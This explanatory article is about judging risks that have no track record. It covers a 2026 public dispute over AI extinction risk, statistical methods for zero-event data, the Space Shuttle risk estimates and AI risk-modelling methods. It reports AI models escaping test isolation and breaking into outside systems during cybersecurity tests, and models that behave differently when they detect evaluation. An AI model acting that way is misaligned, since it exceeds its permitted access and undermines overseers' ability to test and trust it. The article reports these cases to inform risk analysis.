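# Judging threats that have no track record

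## Dangers that have not yet happened, and the argument over them

A threat without a track record is a possible harm from a technique that nobody has yet used at scale, so nobody has observed its real impact. Someone may have described the technique on paper or made it work in a laboratory, but there is no record of how often it causes harm, like the one insurers have for house fires. People who have to judge such a threat rely instead on calculation, the fate of earlier warnings, controlled experiments, the first few incidents, and forecasts. Every new technology raises this problem, and in the autumn of 2026 it became the subject of a public dispute over artificial intelligence.

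### The quarrel of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. He wrote on X that Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, were "gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they work under, but Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that he did not call it fake. Coxon also said that researchers who see the hazards carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop.

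Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%, and added that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for helping to develop the technology, told the BBC's *Newsnight* that the figure was "not unreasonable". That week, the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, urged governments to secure guarantees on AI safety "before it is too late".

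In July, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity test got round the controls isolating them from the internet and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, an AI start-up. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real systems three times during tests that should have had no internet connection. Hall writes in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that Coxon and Hubinger see such break-ins as early signs of a catastrophe. Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits doesn't dispute what the models did, but he sees the break-ins as security incidents and thinks better security practice is the more attainable place to start.

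Critics answered the extinction warning within days. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, accepted Coxon's posts as decent testimony about what people inside the labs believe, but saw much less reason to think that those people understand the world outside their specialism. He argued that even someone who grants that a machine is superintelligent and hostile still has to explain how it would kill every human being, and said he had never seen a sophisticated explanation. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, complained that the press had hardly asked where the claims came from, because it assumed that people who make a technology must know best.

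In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) called most of the doom scenarios "preposterous", in answer to a blogger who had challenged him to debate them. The exchange continued into November. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, Hollis Robbins (2026) noticed agreement that the heated exchange had obscured: both men think AI is dangerous and want regulation, and neither wants a ban.

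### The case against the alarm

A person who predicts catastrophe without naming a date risks little, because the prediction can never be proved wrong. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* Pinker (2026) makes this argument against the blogger Scott Alexander, who has put the chance of AI extinguishing humanity at between one in five and one in three and has given no dates. Pinker also makes a point of how near 2027 is, since it is the most likely year in *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander co-wrote. This is less fair, because the extermination in the scenario comes in mid-2030. Some people have also made sacrifices to give warnings. Coxon gave up his job and said he was leaving the industry.

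Critics also say that warnings are mostly wrong. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, argues that most predictions by people who work in AI have failed, and that working in the industry makes a commentator less reliable. M. F. Robbins (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse is Extremely Boring Now*, cites the Archbishop of York, who in 1014 told a country overrun by Vikings that the world was nearing its end.

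O'Connell (2026) argues in *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us* that talk of apocalypse feeds a cycle of hype and helps the sector raise capital. Marcus thinks a decade of such talk has mainly made the leading companies richer and more powerful, because investors take "dangerous" to mean "valuable". Both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public when Coxon resigned.

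Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that the heads of these companies gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that researchers with nothing to sell agree with them. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". This is a good answer to the charge of bad faith, but it does not address Marcus's complaint, which is about the effect of the warnings and would stand even if they were all sincere. The survey question also covers a wider range of outcomes than Hubinger's estimate, and the wording Alexander quotes has no ten-year limit, so the two 10% figures support each other less than they seem to.

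The last charge is that talk of extinction draws limited attention away from other dangers. Albergotti (2026), in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, warns that people who accept this talk uncritically will miss likelier trouble, such as economic upheaval as AI changes how people work. Carl Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, is more afraid of people using AI to hurt other people. Hurried legislation also has drawbacks. Michael Lind (2026), in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, argues that existing laws, with modifications, can deal with the threats from AI, and that lawmakers are wrong to treat AI as one technology instead of a tool with separate uses in defence, commerce or medicine.

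### The case for not waiting

Societies usually learn about a technology from its accidents. After a boiler bursts, for example, there is an inquiry, and the next boiler has a better valve. This works when the first accident is survivable and its cause can be fixed afterwards. If a harm is irreversible or very large, the first occurrence may do too much damage to serve as a lesson, and demanding a track record means demanding that the harm happen first. This argument doesn't require the harm to be likely, but it does require some reason to take the danger seriously, because otherwise it would justify precautions against anything anyone can imagine. Marcus's question about the missing steps challenges the argument on this point.

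Part of the reply to him is that the doubters have a track record too. *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026) reviews Pinker's. In 2022, AI models failed at sums as easy as adding one trophy to two. Alexander expected larger models to manage them, and Pinker guessed that they would not. GPT-4 managed them, and by October 2026 an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Alexander grants that progress will level off somewhere, but argues that nobody has a compelling reason to place the ceiling just below human ability. This removes one reason for calm, but leaves open whether a very capable system would turn on people and whether it would succeed.

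The worried side also distrusts the phrase "no evidence", because it often means that nobody has looked, or that those who looked could not see much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review written with guidance from over 100 experts, gives reasons for this distrust. Teams that probe AI systems for weaknesses often miss faults, particularly when they have little time or access, so finding none does not mean the risk is low. Some models can now distinguish tests from real use and behave differently when tested. Developers also hold much of the relevant information and publish only some of it.

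### From an idea to a measured harm

Much of the disagreement comes from people talking about different stages of a threat. Five stages are worth separating, and the example here is AI-written manipulation, the use of chatbots or generated text to change what people believe. Its stage is the one Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026.

1. **Idea.** Someone describes how the harm could come about. Propaganda is old, and the thought of having a machine write it needs no experiment.
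2. **Proof of concept.** Someone shows that the technique works under chosen conditions. Manipulation has passed this point: in experiments, AI-generated content can change people's beliefs as effectively as content written by humans.
3. **First use.** Someone tries it on real targets. Manipulation has passed this point as well, with documented cases.
4. **Wide use.** The technique becomes common among people who want its results. Manipulation had not got this far.
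5. **Measured harm.** Someone establishes how much damage the use did, compared with what would have happened anyway. For manipulation this would mean showing that beliefs or votes moved, and that older propaganda would not have moved them just as well.

A threat can stall at any of these points, and many do. Researchers pay participants in an experiment to read the text, but a real propagandist has to find readers first. Measurement can also lag far behind use. Bengio and colleagues report that criminals already use AI for scams, blackmail and fake intimate images, and that the harm is well documented, but that there is still limited systematic data on how common or severe it is.

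Extinction by AI is at the first stage. Some of its supposed ingredients are at later stages, since in the July break-ins models got out of a test environment and into other people's computers. That is still far from loss of control, which Bengio and colleagues describe as AI operating beyond anyone's control with no clear route back. Hubinger and Dinaburg would disagree about whether getting out of a test is a step towards it.

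### Four things "no evidence" can mean

Someone who says that there is no evidence for a threat may be making any of four claims, and they need different support.

The boldest claim is that the technique does not work. Only a fair attempt that failed can support this, and the attempt has to resemble what a determined person would do. A weaker claim is that the technique may work but nobody has used it. People may lack a motive or have an easier method, so this claim can quickly stop being true. Weaker again is the claim that nobody has detected any use, which depends partly on how hard somebody searches. Anthropic knew of three break-ins by its models in July and had found a fourth by September. The remaining claim is that people have used the technique and it did little harm. Supporting it requires the measurement that comes last in the sequence above, which is usually the hardest to get.

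When people say "there is no evidence" about manipulation, they may mean that the technique does not work or that nobody has tried it, and both claims are false. They may also mean that its use so far has done little damage, which may well be true. A critic can mean the last of these while a worried listener hears the first, and each will think the other is ignoring plain facts. In the extinction dispute, Marcus comes closest to the boldest claim, though he says that nobody has shown how extinction would happen. That is a fair objection to a confident prediction of doom, but it would take much more to prove safety.

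### Counting, when there is little to count

A **base rate** is how often something has happened among comparable past cases. The **reference class** is the set of cases someone has chosen as comparable, and the base rate depends mostly on that choice. If the Coxon warning belongs with end-of-the-world sermons, the base rate of success is zero. Ball would group it with predictions by AI insiders, most of which he counts as failures. Alexander looks instead at confident statements that AI was about to stop improving, which have also done badly. All of these counts can be honest, but they bear on different parts of the question. Alexander's is evidence about how capable the systems will become, while the record of sermons shows how readily people believe the world is about to end.

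**Exposure** here means the number of real opportunities a harm has had to occur, though risk analysts often use the word for what could be lost. Ten years without an incident are reassuring if thousands of people had the means and the motive throughout, but they are almost no evidence of safety if the tool needed to cause the harm arrived last month. Marcus and Hubinger agree that nobody has built a superintelligence, so there has been no exposure, and the absence of disasters so far supports neither side of the argument.

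A **false alarm** is a warning about a danger that turned out to be absent or negligible. A **missed warning** is an early warning that nobody acted on, about a danger that turned out to be real. Coxon's posts could still turn out to be either. The two mistakes do different harm to different people, and a rule that makes one rarer will generally make the other more common.

Likelihood and severity have to be judged separately. A hypothetical threat that is certain to kill a thousand people has the same expected death toll as one with a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing a million. The first will show up in the statistics, while the second almost certainly will not, and someone who knows only the expected toll cannot tell which one to prepare for. Conflating likelihood and severity also distorts the argument, because a horrifying outcome starts to feel probable or an improbable one starts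 to feel mild.

A constructive way to disagree about a risk is to say which part of it one disputes. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, defines risk as R = H × E × V, where H is the probability of a hazard, E is the value of what is at stake, and V is its vulnerability to the hazard. Nobody in the September quarrel doubts that the value at stake in extinction is enormous. Marcus disputes the hazard for the near future. He disputes the vulnerability outright, because he thinks people would be far harder to wipe out than the scenarios allow. Hubinger's 10% combines both factors. It could mean a 20% chance of a hostile superintelligence and a 50% chance that nobody survives it, or a near-certain hostile superintelligence that people would probably defeat. Those two beliefs call for quite different preparations.

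A number on its own also doesn't show how solid the reasoning behind it is, which intelligence agencies report separately as analytic confidence. Hollis Robbins quotes Pinker as calling such numbers "moods with decimal points".

### The evidence dilemma

Governments have to decide what to do while these questions are unsettled, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, but evidence about the risks is slow to emerge and hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work or that do harm. If they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave society vulnerable to serious damage. The dilemma is made worse by the slow pace of major legislation, which typically takes years, while the best AI systems improve from month to month.

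The dilemma is harder for some risks than for others. Bengio and colleagues find robust empirical evidence for some, including harms from AI-generated media and weaknesses in cybersecurity, so the argument for waiting is weak there. For others, especially those that depend on abilities AI may acquire later, the evidence consists of modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory. Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations, and their dilemma favours neither side in the older dispute over whether AI policy should wait for evidence. Lind, with his fear of rushed regulation, and Türk, with his "before it is too late", each present one half of the dilemma as though the other half carried no risk.

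## What calculation can say about an event that has never occurred

Engineers have argued for years about how much comfort to take from a record with no disasters in it. *Estimating Event Probabilities using Zero Failure Data* (Breitung and Maes, 2015) opens with a CBC broadcast from June 2013, in which one speaker called the safety of certain joints on a Canadian gas pipeline "absolute" because nobody had ever reported a failure at the site, and an opponent disagreed. Analysts of industrial plants sometimes hear the same argument in review meetings, according to *What to Do When Nothing Has Happened?* (Freeman, 2011), which adds another statistical tool for the problem to the twelve Freeman had already collected. Zero is almost never the right estimate of the probability of failure, but a clean record does provide some information, and analysts can calculate how much.

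### When a clean record counts

**Bayes' rule** is the formula for revising a probability when new evidence comes in. For a clean record it is:

P(serious | clean) = P(clean | serious) × P(serious) ÷ P(clean)

The vertical bar means "given", and P(serious) is the prior, the probability someone gave to the threat being serious before looking at the record. A harmless threat always leaves a clean record, so the answer depends on how often a serious one would also leave a clean record.

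Suppose an analyst thinks a threat is 50% likely to be serious, meaning that it would cause a major incident in 2% of months. Over 60 months, a serious threat would have about a 30% chance of causing no incident, since 0.98⁶⁰ ≈ 0.30. Out of 100 such threats, 50 would be harmless and have clean records, and about 15 of the 50 serious ones would also have clean records by luck. Serious threats would then account for 15 of the 65 clean records, so a clean record lowers the probability from 50% to 23%. If the threat has existed for only five months, a serious one would have a 90% chance of causing no incident. Serious threats would then account for 45 of the 95 clean records, and the probability would fall only to 47%.

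The saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is therefore wrong as a general rule, though it is good advice about the five-month case. People can also respond correctly to the same record and still disagree widely. After the 60 quiet months, someone who started at 95% should still be at 85%, and someone who started at 5% should be below 2%.

### Ceilings and best guesses

An analyst who would rather not name a prior can ask a different question: how high could the rate be, given that nothing has happened? Suppose the event has the same unknown chance p of happening in each of n trials. The chance of a completely clean run is then (1 − p)ⁿ. A high p makes a clean run unlikely, so the ceiling is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

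(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n.

Under the **rule of three**, if an event has not occurred in n cases, the upper 95% confidence bound on its probability is about 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who were reporting no deaths in their series of keyhole operations. They recommended it for series of more than 30 patients, because the approximation gets worse as n shrinks.

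Sixty months without an incident give a ceiling of 3/60, or about 5% a month. At that rate, the chance of an incident in the coming year would be a little under half. But suppose the technique depends on a tool that came out a year ago. Nobody could have used the technique in the first 48 months, so those months are not evidence about its rate of use, and n is 12. The shortcut then gives a ceiling of 25% a month, and the exact equation gives 22%. Five years without an incident may thus be compatible with a 95% chance of one in the coming year, which is what a rate of 22% a month implies, if the means to cause it are new.

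The ceiling is not a best guess. The oldest recipe for one is **Laplace's rule of succession**, after the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. It starts by treating every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. It then weights each value by the chance (1 − p)ⁿ that it would have produced the clean run, and takes the average:

∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 2)

For 60 quiet months this comes to 1/62, or 1.6% a month, and for 12 it comes to 1/14, or about 7%.

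The starting assumption only sounds neutral. Winkler, Smith and Fryback point out in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* that it implies an even chance that the event happens in more than half of all trials, which nobody believes about, say, a severe reaction to a medical dye. Other starting assumptions that statisticians also consider neutral give very different answers when the count is zero. After ten trials without the event, the 95% ceiling can be anywhere from nearly zero to 24%, depending on the assumption.

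Winkler and colleagues would rather include what people already know in the calculation. In their main example, an old dye causes serious reactions in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and 167 patients have taken a new one without a serious reaction. The rule of three gives a ceiling of 1.8% for the new dye's reaction rate, twelve times the old dye's rate. If doctors expect the new dye to resemble the old one, and are 95% sure that it is no more than five times as dangerous, the ceiling drops to 0.11%.

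They also object that a deliberately cautious number can become incautious when it is used in another calculation. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three puts the test's false-positive rate at no more than 3 in 13,000. Using that ceiling in Bayes' rule, for a disorder that affects one baby in 250,000, gives a probability below 2% that she was ill. The best estimate of the false-positive rate gives about 5%, so the cautious ceiling understates the risk to her.

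The advice to use prior knowledge is sound, but it works best when there is a similar past case, as when a new dye can be compared with an old one. For a new kind of attack, people disagree about which past cases are comparable, and expressing their views as prior probabilities doesn't resolve that disagreement.

Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, object that the rule of three gives only a worst case, when people also want to know the most likely risk, and that it makes treatments hard to compare. They propose 2/(5n) instead, which approximates the estimate that minimizes the largest expected error. In one of their examples, a hospital changes how it manages sepsis and then sees no preventable deaths among 50 patients. The national rate was 1%. The rule of three allows a risk of up to 6%, while their formula gives 0.8%, which they take as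 a sign of improvement. This overstates the evidence. Even without any improvement, there would be a 61% chance of seeing no preventable deaths among 50 patients, so this result is only weak evidence that anything changed.

Quigley and Revie (2011) point out in *Estimating the Probability of Rare Events* that multiplying several 95% ceilings together gives a ceiling much more pessimistic than 95%, because the true values are unlikely to all be near their ceilings at once. They also criticise switching to a special method only after the data show no events, because this makes the method's benefits hard to assess.

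| Record | 95% ceiling, exact | Laplace's rule | Quigley and colleagues' formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 quiet months, technique usable throughout | 4.9% a month | 1.6% | 0.7% |
| 60 quiet months, technique usable in the last 12 | 22% a month | 7.1% | 3.3% |

The choice of formula changes the answer about sevenfold, and the number of months counted changes it four- or fivefold. Of the two, the number of months is the one somebody could find out, but people tend to argue about the formula.

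### What the sums take for granted

All these formulas depend on a known exposure, which a count of months measures only roughly. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, note that the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper bound on that risk. That bound applies only to attackers with the tools available in those years.

The formulas also hold only if every incident is detected. If investigators detect only half of all incidents, 60 months without a detected incident bound the monthly rate of detected incidents at 5%, and the real rate could be twice that. This is a serious problem for techniques meant to go unnoticed, such as covert propaganda or data theft.

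A third assumption, that p stays the same from trial to trial, suits machine parts such as pipeline joints better than people, who can choose when to act. Criminals may leave a new technique alone for years because an old one still pays, then all adopt it within weeks when a new defence blocks the old one. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a paper based on a workshop with 22 experts, describes how attackers and defenders keep changing tactics in response to each other, both during an attack and from month to month. A clean record against such opponents reflects what they have preferred to do so far, so it cannot set an upper limit on what they will do once their incentives change.

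Finally, a disaster that killed everyone would leave no observers, so all observers find a clean record, whether such disasters are rare or common. In Bayes' rule, P(clean | serious) becomes 100%, so the record doesn't change the probability that the threat is serious. This effect is called **observer selection**, and it weakened a real safety argument. Physicists had argued that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven in the United States could not destroy the Earth, partly because natural cosmic rays cause similar collisions all the time and the Earth, the Moon and the stars are still here. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) recounts that after the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival proves little. Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the argument using the rate at which planets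 form. If such disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed rather late. They calculated that the risk was below one in a trillion a year.

Observer selection matters only for harms that would leave no one to observe them. It makes the fact that AI has not killed us all yet less reassuring, but it does not bias the record of AI-assisted fraud, or even of attacks that would kill a million people.

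### Splitting an unseen event into steps

Events that have never happened often have parts that happen regularly. Gelman (2005) discusses estimating the chance that a single vote decides an American presidential election. There have been only fifty-odd elections, too few to estimate the chance by counting, and purely theoretical models gave silly answers. He and two colleagues took the structure of their model from theory and estimated some of its main components from real data. For other rare events, he suggests similarly using data to estimate the more common "precursor" events and theory for the step from those to the rare one.

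Safety engineers have used fault trees and event trees since at least 1975, when an American study of nuclear reactors applied them on a large scale. A fault tree starts from the accident and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. An event tree starts from one failure and branches forward through everything that might follow. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) explains how to adapt both methods to AI, and argues that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook how one step depends on another.

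Suppose that a cyberattack needs three steps: getting into a network, avoiding detection, and disabling a critical machine, and that attackers succeed at each step 10% of the time. If the steps are independent, the chance that an attack succeeds is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000.

Suppose the 10% is an average. One attacker in ten is skilled and succeeds at each step 55% of the time, while the other nine succeed 5% of the time. The average for each step is still 10%. But a skilled attacker completes all three steps 17% of the time (0.55³), and since one attacker in ten is skilled, the overall chance is about 1.7%, or 1 in 60. That is about 17 times the 1 in 1,000 we would get by treating the steps as independent. With a fourth step of the same kind, the independent estimate falls to 1 in 10,000 but the actual chance only falls to about 1 in 110, so anyone who assumes independence can make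 a threat look negligible by listing enough steps.

Multiplication is still correct if each number is the chance of success *given* success at the earlier steps. An attacker who has got into the network is more likely than not to be one of the skilled ones, so the right figure is about 33% for the second step and about 52% for the third. The error comes from asking an expert how often attackers in general evade detection, then applying the answer to attackers who have already got inside.

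When the steps are alternatives, dependence instead lowers the chance of success. If any one of three methods would be enough, and each works 10% of the time, the chance that at least one works is 27% if they are independent. With the same mixture of skilled and unskilled attackers, it is 22%, because the methods tend to fail together.

AI can be a common cause of this kind. Jackson and colleagues observe that a model useful for writing malicious software is likely to be good at evading detection too. A new model that doubles the chance of success at each of three steps makes the whole chain eight times as likely to succeed, and an analyst who studies its effect on one step at a time could easily miss this combined effect.

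### When the calculation is the weakest part

Long chains can produce extremely small numbers, and such numbers deserve suspicion. Ord and colleagues point out that a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion has really given the probability on condition that its own argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

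P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument contains a serious flaw, and if it does, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the report's one in a billion. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong. Refining the calculation to lower the report's figure to one in a trillion would make practically no difference.

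Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so an assumed error rate of 1 in 1,000 is not harsh. They sort errors into those in the theory, the model and the calculation. Lord Kelvin's theory was incomplete when he put the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years, because nobody yet knew about heat from radioactivity. The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb test in 1954 had the right theory, but their model left out a reaction in one form of lithium, and the bomb exploded with 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric. Even a tiny chance of such a slip adds up over many steps. One safety argument for the RHIC needed about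 30 steps to reach a risk below two in a billion a year, and an error rate of 1 in 10,000 per step would give a 0.3% chance that the argument was flawed somewhere.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who had worked on the safety of the Large Hadron Collider in Geneva, once spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is reliable enough to support such a low all-things-considered probability.

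A hidden flaw could also mean that the risk is lower than the report says, but Ord and colleagues point out that when the reported figure is almost zero, practically any other value is higher. The size of the correction depends on P(X | not A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails, which nobody knows. If it is one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total in the example is only two in a billion. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, an essay on the same problem, gives a case where the correction vanishes. Someone who has misunderstood how a lottery works, perhaps because the organisers have fixed it, still has no reason to think that they fixed it in favour of one particular player called Bob, so the estimate of Bob's chance doesn't change. If a safety argument is flawed, the reader has to fall back on what they believed about the risk before reading it,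 which differs from person to person.

Ord and colleagues say few people would claim to have much idea how likely the LHC would be to destroy the Earth if the argument for its safety were flawed. They instead calculate how low that probability would have to be for the risk to be acceptable. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, and the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability would have to be below 0.15%. They could find no substantive argument for so low a figure, and wanted one before relying on the safety report.

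One practical recommendation is to use several arguments that do not fail together. The LHC's study of black holes had three, and the last two would hold even if the first were wrong. It argued that tiny black holes would evaporate almost at once. If they did not evaporate, they would probably keep an electric charge, and then cosmic rays would already have produced dangerous ones. If they were both stable and neutral, they would either grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

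The correction matters for tiny probabilities but hardly changes moderate ones. Adding one in a million to Hubinger's 10% makes almost no difference, and if an argument claims that disaster is nearly certain, doubt about the argument lowers the estimate. The same reasoning applies to doubts about the correction itself. Even if there is a 90% chance that Ord and colleagues are mistaken and the report's one in a billion should stand, the remaining 10% chance that they are right raises the estimate to about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

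### The Space Shuttle's estimates

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the loss of the Space Shuttle *Challenger* and its crew in 1986, on the programme's 25th flight. He asked people at NASA how likely a flight was to end in such a loss. Working engineers put the chance at roughly 1 in 100, and management put it at 1 in 100,000. Feynman remarked in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that, at the managers' figure, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

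The 24 safe flights before *Challenger* could not show whether the risk of losing a shuttle was 1 in 100 per flight, as the engineers estimated, or 1 in 100,000, as the managers did. By the method behind the rule of three, they ruled out only a risk above about 12% per flight. Twenty-four safe flights in a row were 79% likely if the engineers were right and nearly certain if the managers were, so the record only slightly favoured the managers' estimate. The accident was much stronger evidence, because a loss within 25 flights had a probability of 22% if the engineers were right and 0.025% if the managers were. This shifted the odds towards the engineers by a factor of almost 900.

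Other rockets had provided better evidence before the accident. A safety officer had reviewed nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets and found 121 failures. Because these included early problems with new designs, Feynman thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 was reasonable for mature rockets. Special care might reduce the rate to below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials set this base rate aside because those rockets had carried no crew.

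NASA officials also treated earlier Shuttle flights as evidence of safety, despite damage that should have warned them. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the boosters on several of those flights, though the seals were not designed to erode. Because the Shuttles returned safely, officials considered the erosion tolerable. They claimed a safety factor of three because the erosion had reached only a third of the depth at which a seal would fail. Feynman compared their reliance on past success to taking comfort from surviving the first shot in Russian roulette.

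Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, collected the formal estimates made over the life of the programme:

| Year | Basis | Chance of losing the crew on one flight |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Engineering judgement | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| 1983 | More use of failure data | about 1 in 35 |
| 1995 | NASA's first in-house model, covering part of the system | 1 in 131 |
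| 1998 | A similar, unpublished model | 1 in 234 |
| 2003–2010 | Full models, after the loss of *Columbia* | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 |

The Shuttle flew 135 times, and NASA lost two, about 1 in 68. If management's estimate had been right, the chance of losing two or more would have been around one in a million. The engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 was fairly close to the average, but it was probably too low for the early flights. Using its final model and everything it had learned, NASA later put the risk on the first flight at 1 in 12. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that just before *Challenger*, the real risk was about five times what a detailed model of that time would have shown. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) found that the risk hardly improved over the first 25 flights and fell significantly only after accidents had revealed its causes.

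The 1983 estimate came within a factor of three of the hindsight figure for the first flight because it paid more attention to how often rockets had failed. The Shuttle programme's manager, John Shannon, was therefore too generous when, looking back on the study, he said that "there was no way to know at the time", in a newspaper interview that collectSPACE reproduced.

New launch vehicles generally fail more often on early flights than their risk models predict. Cross and Vesely explain in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* that the models typically describe a mature vehicle, after testing and use have removed many of its early faults. Benjamin and colleagues found that new rocket systems failed in 28% of their first five launches, compared with about 7% of launches over the systems' whole lives.

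Step-by-step models have done better elsewhere. The 1975 reactor study predicted one core meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years. By the end of 2012 there had been three in about 15,000 reactor-years, roughly four times the predicted rate. If the prediction had been exactly right, the chance of three or more would have been about 4%. But Benjamin and colleagues attribute only Fukushima to a risk that the study covered. One meltdown in 15,000 reactor-years is close to the predicted rate, so the study was about right on the risks it included. It missed the causes of the other two accidents. At Three Mile Island the control room lacked adequate diagnostic equipment, and at Chernobyl the operators took actions that no risk analysis of the time included.

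### Models of AI risk

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) uses the *Challenger* case to argue that AI differs from it only in degree: the Shuttle's engineers had no large statistical trials of the Shuttle either, and relied on rough expert judgement because they had to decide whether to launch. This is fair, but the difference is large. Feynman could consult records of nearly 2,900 rocket flights, and nobody has a comparable record of dangerous AI systems. An AI system might also change its behaviour to pass an inspection, which a rubber seal cannot do.

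In December 2025, Murray and colleagues published a six-step method meant to make such judgement systematic. They tested it mainly on cyberattacks.

1. Choose scenarios, each a combination of an attacker, a target and a type of attack. Their lists allow 560 combinations, and they keep the most plausible and revealing ones.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each stage, and the damage from a success.
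3. Estimate all of these for a world without AI assistance, using past incidents where possible.
4. Pick measurable signs of what an AI model can do, usually its scores on sets of test tasks.
5. Ask experts how the estimates would change if attackers had a model able to do tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Combine everything by Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a value for each uncertain quantity thousands of times and records the spread of results.

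The calculation gives a range for the expected damage in a year. The marginal risk from AI is the difference between that damage and the damage expected without AI. The calculation also shows which stage holds attackers back most, and therefore where a defence would help.

Every result depends on the experts' judgements, whose accuracy is a separate question. Murray and colleagues checked the process by giving a cybersecurity reviewer twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasons for them. He objected to all three, so he was evidently reading critically, but one reviewer's success at spotting planted errors doesn't show that the other nine probabilities were accurate.

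They acknowledge the method's omissions. They can represent a shared cause, such as an attacker's skill, by linking it to several stages, but for simplicity they avoid more elaborate treatments of correlation. Their model does not account for the likelihood that more criminals will try an attack once it works more often. It also gives a zero chance of success to any route they have not thought of, and it probably understates risks where a few extreme events cause most of the damage.

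Jackson and other colleagues proposed a second method earlier in 2026. It focuses on whether a risk has crossed a threshold at which regulators should act, for instance by ordering an audit or a pause. It maps the causes of AI-enabled cyberattacks, including the defences, as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each factor has a probability that depends on the factors feeding into it. New evidence about one factor then changes the estimates for the others. Murray and colleagues follow particular attacks in detail, while this method tries to capture how the parts of the whole system affect one another. Its diagrams cannot contain loops, so it struggles to represent attackers and defenders responding to each other. The number of probabilities that experts must supply can also grow exponentially.

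*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, July 2026) uses a simpler formula to compare the safety limits that different AI companies set for themselves. The formula calculates expected harm by multiplying the number of attempts in a year by the chance of success and the damage from each success. The paper uses conditional probabilities for the stages of an attack, as the arithmetic requires, but it applies the same probabilities to skilled and unskilled attackers and neglects correlation between stages, which is the error in the three-step example.

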